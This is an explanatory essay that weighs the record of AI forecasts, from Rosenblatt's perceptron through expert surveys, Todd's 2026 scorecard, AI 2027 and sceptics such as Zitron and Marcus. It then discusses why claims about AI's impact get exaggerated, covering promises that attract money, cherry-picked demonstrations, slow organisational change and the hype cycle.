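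The *perceptron* was an early neural network, a program that learns to sort inputs by adjusting the strength of its connections. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, and the US Navy demonstrated it in July 1958, when it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about fifty attempts. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a computer that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The article gave no date for this, but it said a machine that could read and write would be ready in about a year and cost $100,000. It also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly. More than half a century later, neural networks vastly larger than Rosenblatt's routinely do both.

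Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this history in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy. He found that early optimism about human-level AI was real but concentrated between about 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate the best-known predictions. The proposal for the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, for example, aimed for a significant advance on one or more problems, although a popular story says the scientists there expected to solve AI in one summer. After 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the 1980s was about commercial expert systems, whose sales forecasts were wrong for separate reasons. For much of the past seventy years, then, AI researchers were not promising human-level machines.

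Hinton's forecast about radiologists had a second deadline that people tend to leave out. AI Forecast Ledger grades it against the five years he gave first, but in the same remarks he said it might take ten, and those ran out in November 2026. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong even by the longer deadline. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower version has some support. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44%, though radiologists still decided whom to call back.

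Elon Musk has given several dates for AI that surpasses people. In July 2020 he said it would take less than five years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in December 2024 he thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said it would happen by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. AI did not surpass people by either of the first two dates. But between July 2020 and January 2026 his predicted date slipped by only about two years, so the wait he was predicting shrank from five years to one or two. His forecasts for self-driving cars were worse. In December 2015 he already expected "complete autonomy" in about two years.

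### A larger sample of old predictions

People remember these forecasts partly because they failed, so a wider collection is better evidence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed one in 2012. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of those put it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

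Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts traced the mistaken comparison with non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters again, people working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and people outside the field gave later ones. These differences don't show which group was right. The early dates from people building general AI partly reflect who chooses that work, since someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of building it.

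The cluster of forecasts that put AI 15 to 25 years ahead suggests that many forecasters weren't working from evidence about the technology, since the predicted distance stayed the same for decades while the evidence changed. The cluster also supports the joke that AI is always twenty years away. But a forecast of "twenty years" made in 2010 points to 2030, which hasn't arrived, and the failure of forecasts from 1960 and 1980 is weak evidence about whether those from 2010 will fail too.

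### How researchers' dates moved

Surveys avoid some of these problems by putting the same question to many researchers at once. Grace and her colleagues have run a series of surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. Their main question is when there will be an even chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask the same question about every occupation.

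| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2140 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT's release between the second and third surveys is probably the main reason for that shift.

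The gap between the last two columns is harder to explain. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet researchers put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time needed to deploy AI in the economy, but the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues also note that changing a question's framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Individual dates from these surveys therefore deserve little weight, though a large shift between two surveys with the same wording probably reflects a change of mind.

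The 2016 survey also asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these forecasts shortly after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that overall the researchers had got the pace "just right". But some individual forecasts were wrong, in both directions. The median researcher had expected AI to write a passable high-school essay in 2026, and ChatGPT did so in 2022. AI still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds as well as people, though researchers had expected both by then.

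### The Millennium problems

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 another survey in the series asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

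Forecasters who answered later did somewhat better. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers about once a month since mid-2025. It also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In *Wave 2* (2025), it asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

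Those numbers are close to what someone could get without considering AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one more is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. Many of the experts who gave low numbers argued from this base rate. Others thought the problems needed new concepts that current AI couldn't produce, or pointed out that the Clay rules require a two-year wait after publication before anyone can win the prize.

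Experts who gave high numbers often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Some of the pessimists dismissed this as a corporate pronouncement, and one preferred the view of the Clay Institute's president that AI was "very far away" from producing anything serious about these problems. The latest date in Hassabis's range was July 2026, and a rival company published its solution two months after that. Although Hassabis had a product to promote, his forecast was much more accurate than the median forecast of 1,000 researchers. People still had good reason to be wary of such claims, and they got another in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

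### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that maths was only the most extreme case of forecasters underestimating AI progress. In October 2026 he compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that only company leaders had overestimated it, mostly by a little.

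| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
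| Share of work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

*Annualised* revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most other people's but still far too low.

Todd attributes his errors to AI progress speeding up in 2024. He didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 erred in the same way. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, and she went only a little higher because she wasn't sure the recent acceleration was real.

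His other mistake was to expect steady progress to add a fixed amount to a low score, when it tends to multiply the score instead. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months would bring it to 10% two years after the 2% score, while doubling would bring it to 32%. The doubling has to stop by 100%, but a benchmark can still look hopeless for years and then be nearly solved a year later.

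### Checking Todd against the panel

Most of this agrees with what LEAP itself has published. For FrontierMath, Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 75% by 2030, the median member of the public expected 50%, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. A score of 94% in September 2026 beats nearly all of them by over four years. (LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so its published questions offer no direct match for Todd's end-of-2026 figure.)

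The time horizon was closer to the forecasts than Todd's account suggests. He says it had already reached forecasters' three hours in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts from an April and May 2026 survey of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That exceeded the public's forecast and fell slightly short of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

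The panel's forecast for AI-assisted work may have been too low because of the starting figure it was given, rather than because forecasters underestimated growth. LEAP told the panel that generative AI assisted about 2% of American work hours in late 2024, but a later version of the same research put the share at 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Someone who expected the share to double by the end of 2025 would have answered 4%, roughly the revised figure for late 2024. If 4.1% is comparable with the later figure of 5.7%, the share grew by about 40%, so that forecaster would have overestimated growth and still given too low a number.

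Todd also had a stake in the finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He also publishes a newsletter on the subject. He did publish his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave to a Millennium Prize Problem being solved by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

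The timing of Todd's scorecard matters more than his motives. In October, when he wrote it, some forecasts for the end of December had already proved too low, but none could yet have proved too high. He mentions one of his own forecasts that might still prove too high, a median of $225 billion for the revenue of all the leading AI companies. The timing can't explain the FrontierMath result, where AI beat forecasts for 2030, but any scorecard of forecasts that haven't expired will find more underestimates than overestimates.

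### Company leaders and the rule of six to 18 months

Todd suggests that people would have done pretty well if they had expected whatever company leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

Hassabis's remark about Navier–Stokes fits, since he said 12 to 18 months and it took 20. Dario Amodei's forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months is harder to judge. AI Forecast Ledger counts it as missed, and one of the LEAP experts called it "a fantastic dud". In October 2025 Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. If he meant code at companies like his own, he was about a month late. Most listeners took him to mean all the code that people write for a living, and that had probably not come true even by September 2026, 18 months after the forecast.

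The rule is only useful for short deadlines. Applied to Musk's 2020 forecast of "less than five years", it would give him until 2035. It is also based on 18 months of results, so it leaves out any promise that took longer than that to come true. The leaders' largest claims are still unresolved, so Todd's conclusion that leaders were only a little too optimistic can't cover them. Murphy and colleagues quote Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman's forecast that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

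### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

Some people predicted the pace well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered an online survey, mostly before or early in 2025. They were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

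| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
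| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is a slight exaggeration. This group was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and too optimistic about a third. Their accuracy lends some support to their view of AI. But those in the group who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better than the rest, so predicting next year's benchmark scores and predicting when human-level AI will arrive seem to be different skills.

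Respondents' least accurate forecast was for revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which presented an August 2024 figure as the December figure. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual result.

Other groups made the error Todd describes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers predictions made in 2022. Language models did much better than expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters were further off than specialists. The best geopolitical forecasters learn to assume that things will mostly continue as before, which usually works but probably hurt them here.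 Superforecasters may have adapted since. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

### *AI 2027*, graded by its own writers

The scenario *AI 2027* made bolder forecasts than any of these panels. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it too optimistic, estimating that progress had run at 65% of the pace it described, and later revising that to about 75%. Todd cites a more recent estimate of 70% to 90%. Much of the spread comes from the averaging method. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, while grouping them by category first gives 58% to 66%.

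The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the pace the writers' model implied, but 66% of the pace on the curve they had published by mistake.

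Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and they had some freedom in judging the descriptive ones, such as the prediction that AI agents would struggle to gain widespread use in mid-2025, which they rated correct. But they published every quantitative prediction with its outcome, and their main result was that progress had reached only 65% of the pace they predicted. In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

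### The doubters' dates

Critics of AI have made dated forecasts too. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with over 80,000 subscribers, is one of the most widely quoted. The programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* because people cite Zitron as someone who has looked at the numbers. Luu begins by disclosing his own possible conflicts of interest, which are index funds, a few small investments in start-ups and a failed interview at an AI company.

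In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that Meta, Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, Google's rose by 15% and 23%, and Microsoft's by 17% and 18%. Luu criticizes Zitron's reasoning as much as the result, because his evidence for Meta's decline was an outside estimate of Facebook's user numbers, when Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall.

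Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, quotes Luu's finding that Zitron expected the coding company Cursor to sell cheaply and considered even $10 billion implausible. Cursor sold for $60 billion in 2026. Zitron also said the AI bubble would burst "no later than Q2 2026", but it did not. He could still be right that companies are spending more on data centres than customers will ever pay back, but that is a separate claim with no date.

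Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025. Most of Zitron's later claims either couldn't be tested or were about dates that hadn't arrived. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, quotes his recent claim that language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" once one removes "all of the insane financialization". Two companies were already earning at more than three times that rate. The claim is *too vague to score* because nobody knows how much revenue to remove. Heer wants better critics of AI, not fewer. Zitron's record is poor evidence against the economists and journalists who have more carefully raised similar worries about spending.

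Gary Marcus has a more mixed record. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, he published an essay titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted mathematical progress of the kind AI later made, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Both of Marcus's judgements were wrong. But in March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no massive advance, no reliable fix for AI inventing facts and only modest profits, which was mostly right, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks one of his forecasts for 2025 as correct. In this small sample, he was more accurate in predicting that a known weakness would last another year than in predicting what the technology couldn't achieve.

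Jessica Taylor's 2023 prediction, in the same collection, is a good example of how to express doubt. Taylor wrote down an exact word puzzle that language models failed and predicted that, even if they solved it by 2025, they would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. Taylor later marked the prediction as false and wrote that the mistake had been to underestimate progress, especially from reasoning models.

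### The plateau after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many people were disappointed. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

People had reason to be disappointed by GPT-5. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written two weeks after the release, found no very large jump that year despite much bigger training runs. He had thought AI might have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He also found that the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and around 210 over the longer run, so progress had been faster than usual even though people had concluded that it had stopped.

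Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, and even the lowest plausible estimate of its time horizon is more than double GPT-5's. People who saw GPT-5 as no great leap over the models just before it were right, but the further conclusion that AI had reached a plateau was wrong within months. Greenblatt's forecast of eight hours was right but about half a year early.

### Why old forecasts ran high and recent ones low

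Much of the apparent contradiction goes away once capability and impact have separate scores.

| | Before about 2000 | Since about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Too high (chess, theorems, the perceptron) | Mostly too low (maths, computer use, time horizons) |
| Impact | Too high (expert-system markets) | Too high for jobs, too low for AI companies' revenue |

Open Philanthropy found the same split in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Todd underestimated almost all the technical progress but correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now. The claims that AI was underestimated and that it was overhyped can therefore both be true, the first of technical progress and the second of effects on the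 labour market.

Revenue does not fit the pattern neatly, because it is a measure of AI's impact and forecasters underestimated it. It can grow very quickly when a few industries buy heavily and still be small relative to the economy. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is about a third of one percent of American output, and some of it comes from other countries.

The 1958 forecasts were wrong even about capability, since world-class chess came 29 years later than predicted. Simon and Newell had a handful of programs that worked on small problems and no measurements of how fast such programs were improving. Todd and Cotra had years of data, and went wrong by not trusting the part that showed faster improvement. This suggests that a capability forecast is more reliable when it extends a measured trend than when it generalises from an impressive demonstration, although trends can end.

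Judging recent forecasts by benchmarks may also make them look too pessimistic about useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular projections with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, time horizons projected from a general index of benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for the path in *AI 2027* were above 110. These comparisons use extrapolated horizons, not METR's direct measurements, and company research is messier than a test with clear instructions. Still, a factor of 33 is the difference between a full working week and a little over an hour. Someone who predicted in 2024 that AI would struggle with ordinary research work in 2026 may have been closer to the truth than benchmark scores suggest.

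The largest forecasts about impact are still unresolved. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and in August 2025 Musk agreed with a post saying that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. LEAP also asked what share of its panel would describe progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030, meaning that AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days and weeks. The forecast was 23%. LEAP reports this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but expecting 23% of the panel to choose that description is different from giving the scenario a 23% chance of happening.

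## Explanations for exaggerated claims

Practitioners have usually overstated AI's effects on jobs and markets, even in years when most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do. Critics and scholars have offered several explanations, which fit different kinds of claim. For example, the slowness of organisations can explain why a working system changed an industry very little, but not why AutoGPT failed at simple questions.

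### Promises that attract money

Researchers in the *sociology of expectations* study how promises about a technology affect its development. A promise attracts investment, skilled people and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. In 1993 the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente, one of the first in the field, treated a promise as a kind of unwritten contract. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) quotes his view that promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) developed the idea, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies it to essays about artificial general intelligence.

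Promises also help organisations coordinate when none of them is in charge. According to Shi and Herniman's *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (2023), Kornelia Konrad and colleagues studied the excitement over fuel cells and concluded that shared expectations gave very different organisations a common reference point. In AI, a chipmaker, a power company and a builder of data centres may each invest partly because they expect the others to.

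A company that overstates next year's AI model may raise enough money to build something close to it. This works unusually well in modern AI because money buys computing power, and more computing power has so far helped to produce better models. It works less well when money can't buy what is missing. MD Anderson's spending on Watson, for example, couldn't make up for the shortage of patients with rare responses to cancer drugs.

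Promises can also distort what people work on. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter by a panel of AI researchers chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, mentions social scientists who looked for new occupations for displaced truck drivers, relying on forecasts of self-driving trucks that proved wildly optimistic. In the panel's survey, 74% of those who answered said that hype drives the direction of AI research. That figure is weak evidence, because only about a third of the survey's respondents answered these questions, and they were asked *how* the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research, not whether it was.

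The theory's main weakness is that it fits success and failure equally well. Brown and Michael themselves call representations of the future powerful but "highly unreliable". Their main case is transplanting animal organs into people, which had attracted ambitious promises for years without becoming an ordinary treatment. Measuring how much promises matter would require comparing technologies that looked equally good at the start but received different amounts of promotion, and such pairs are hard to find.

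Brown and Michael suggest, more testably, that expectations vary with how close people are to the research. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had noticed something similar in missile guidance. The people who built the systems knew how uncertain the systems were, while people who were committed to a system but hadn't built it were more confident. The reactions to the agents of 2023 partly fit this pattern. Chen, who had read the code, was more cautious than the journalist Kahn, but Richards wrote AutoGPT and still presented it as a way to get rich.

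### Whether people with a stake judge worse

Jenson, a designer who once managed Google's mobile design group, argues in *Hype is a Business Tool* (2025) that companies know their funding will run out and promise as much as they can to raise more before it does. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that some people are much better placed than others to create hype, and that charismatic leaders often champion it.

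Founders do have an incentive to exaggerate, since they can gain from a bold promise this year and may not suffer if it fails in five. But Jenson asserts this motive without testing it, and treats warnings about job losses as manipulation without evidence of what the speakers believed. One of Jenson's examples sounds absurd but can't be scored yet, because its deadline is in the 2060s. About a decade and a half ago, an online-education pioneer predicted that only ten universities would remain in 50 years.

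Finance offers better evidence that having a stake biases judgement. In 1999 Roni Michaely and Kent Womack reported that newly listed shares did worse when recommended by analysts at the bank that had sold them to the public than when recommended by analysts elsewhere.

No comparison so far settles whether people with a stake have been less accurate about AI. The vendors of the 1980s and IBM's sales staff promised too much. But in Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, company leaders did better than superforecasters and the public, who had less to gain. Critics can have a stake too, since a writer whose subscribers expect to read that AI is a bubble may lose some by changing position.

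People with a financial stake in AI often also know more about it, which makes the effect of their bias hard to measure. An engineer at an AI company may have used next year's model and may also own shares whose price depends on it, so the engineer's forecasts gain accuracy from the extra knowledge but lose some to bias. A fair test would ask company staff and equally well-informed people with nothing to gain to forecast the same events by the same dates. LEAP already surveys company staff alongside academics, but few outsiders are equally well informed because companies keep their unreleased models private.

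### Showing the one success in ten

A practitioner can mislead people without saying anything false by publishing only the best of several recordings. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt. If its maker records ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 22 attempts, the chance is 90%. Viewers who see only a successful recording can't tell that the agent usually fails.

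Videos of successful attempts can make an agent look more reliable than it is without anyone planning it. If 1,000 people each try an agent once and it succeeds 10% of the time, about 100 of them will succeed, and those 100 are probably the most likely to post a video. Someone scrolling through the videos could watch dozens of successes even though about 900 attempts failed.

How much a demonstration should persuade anyone therefore depends on who chose it. Suppose a viewer thinks an agent's success rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%:

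| What the viewer sees | Chance if the agent is bad | Chance if the agent is good | Viewer's new estimate that the agent is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the first attempt, on a task the viewer chose | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| The best of ten attempts, which succeeded | 65% | Nearly 100% | 61% |

Even a bad agent would almost certainly do well in at least one of hundreds of attempts, so a video of the best attempt would be almost no evidence that the agent is reliable.

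Selective or staged demonstrations may explain some exaggerated claims. Fan warned in 2023 that most impressive demonstrations of AutoGPT were cherry-picked, and GPT-4's results in WebArena were inconsistent enough that a success to film would have been easy to find. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and drawings in real time, then confirmed that it had used still images and written prompts. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from a European think tank, argues that many sceptics underestimate AI but acknowledges a striking gap between polished demonstrations and unpredictable everyday use.

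People select failures in the same way. Social media users have shared many examples of chatbots miscounting the letters in a simple word, but a model that answered 99 out of 100 such questions correctly would still produce plenty of these examples.

A success selected for a demo still shows that the system has done the task at least once, and it may indicate what the next system will do reliably. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, so a task that a model completes once in ten tries is a much better candidate for improvement than one it never completes. This may be one reason why so many claims are *right but early*.

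Selection of this kind doesn't explain Shumer's essay very well, because he was describing tools he used every day. But daily users can misjudge how much time a tool saves them even when they see all of its failures.

### From a task to a job

In many claims about AI's impact, practitioners conclude that it will soon do a whole job because it does one task well. But a job also includes finding out what needs doing, knowing how the workplace operates, checking the result and taking responsibility if it's wrong.

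In one example from medical diagnosis, CFG describes a controlled study in which doctors working alone diagnosed 74% of cases correctly, doctors with AI 76%, and AI alone 90%. CFG calls this a real-world task, but everyone in the study worked from written case reports, so someone had already talked to the patient, ordered the tests and picked out the relevant facts. The study is strong evidence that AI could diagnose from a written summary. It also suggests that giving doctors a capable tool may not help much, since those with AI scored only two percentage points higher than those working alone.

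The choice of task can reverse the result. CFG also cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The researchers gave other consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. On that problem, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those working without it.

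Hinton's advice about radiologists is the best-known case of this mistake. A time study published in 2013 found that radiologists in Vancouver spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent much of the rest on procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If software had taken over all the image reading and nothing else had changed, a hospital would still have needed about 64% of its radiologists' hours. Faster reading could also lead doctors to order more scans.

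But AI could reduce employment without being able to do a whole job. A hospital that needs 64% as many radiologist hours could employ about a third fewer radiologists. Employers can also give the automated tasks to software and combine the rest into fewer positions. And since nearly every job has some part that AI can't do, a sceptic could use this argument to dismiss any new capability. The argument needs testing against actual work, as Epoch did with its own staff's tasks.

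### Slow changes in organisations

Even a system that can do useful work may take decades to affect the economy. The economic historian Paul David made the classic case for this in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

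The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This layout usually required a new building, which few owners wanted while the old one was still usable. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The big rise in productivity came only in the 1920s, when the motors' share was a little over half.

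Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) is the fullest statement of this view for AI. They argue that however quickly models improve, AI can change the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, and they expect the transformation to take decades. They think adoption should be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" were ones doctors had already recognised. Problems like this give hospitals good reason to test new programs slowly.

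Gill's finding that managerial problems ended many expert systems also fits this explanation, as do recent figures from the research firm Gartner (2026). Gartner reports that only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, and it expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls.

People who expect faster change reply that AI doesn't need new buildings. CFG points out that AI reaches users through networks and devices they already have. It also cites an OpenAI employee's estimate that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months, a decline that took solar power almost 40 years. CFG also argues that AI can help to improve AI, whereas electric motors could not help to improve motors. It adds that some large effects, such as faster scientific progress, don't depend on widespread adoption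 because a few laboratories could produce them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicts "drop-in remote workers", agents that a company could take on like new employees. If such agents existed, they could learn each company's habits and do much of the reorganising themselves, and the comparison with electric motors would no longer hold. The disagreement probably depends mainly on whether AI can adapt in this way. Epoch's models were weak at it, for example at picking up a house style from examples, so as of late 2026 people still had to do most of the adapting.

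More than 60% of organisations told Gartner that they expect to deploy agents within two years. If they do, the share of organisations using agents will rise from 17% to 60%, faster than any change in the history of factory electrification. But an organisation can count as a user if only one department has an agent, whereas David's figures measured how much of the factories' power came from electric motors. The share of work done by agents would be a better comparison, and it is probably much lower than 17%.

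### The hype cycle and its tests

People in the technology industry often expect exaggeration to follow the *hype cycle*, a curve that the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn drew in 1995. After a breakthrough, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early users report poor results, then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity". The curve's vertical axis measures expectations, according to Gartner, so it doesn't show what the technology can do or how many people use it.

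Some technologies fit the pattern of boom, crash and later success well. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) cites Britain's railways and the internet. In both cases investors lost fortunes in a crash, but the boom had raised the money for tracks or cables that later changed the economy. These cases also fit the sociology of expectations, because false promises to investors helped fund a real transformation.

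Researchers who looked beyond the famous examples found a much weaker pattern. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's technology databases for hype cycles and found that the results didn't agree with Gartner's reports. In Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed how well Gartner's predictions had held up and concluded, "Not that well." He found that few technologies went through an identifiable cycle and that Gartner hadn't spotted most of the important technologies early.

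The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement and then a trough of disappointment before reaching widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten don't recover. If both figures describe the same technologies, about 50 in every 100 fall into the trough and 20 of those recover. The other 50 avoid the trough, as cloud computing, solar power and social media did by spreading fairly steadily.

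Other studies are more favourable. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies, most of which followed the general shape of the curve. Shi and Herniman describe an analysis of several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of hype in all three technologies it covered.

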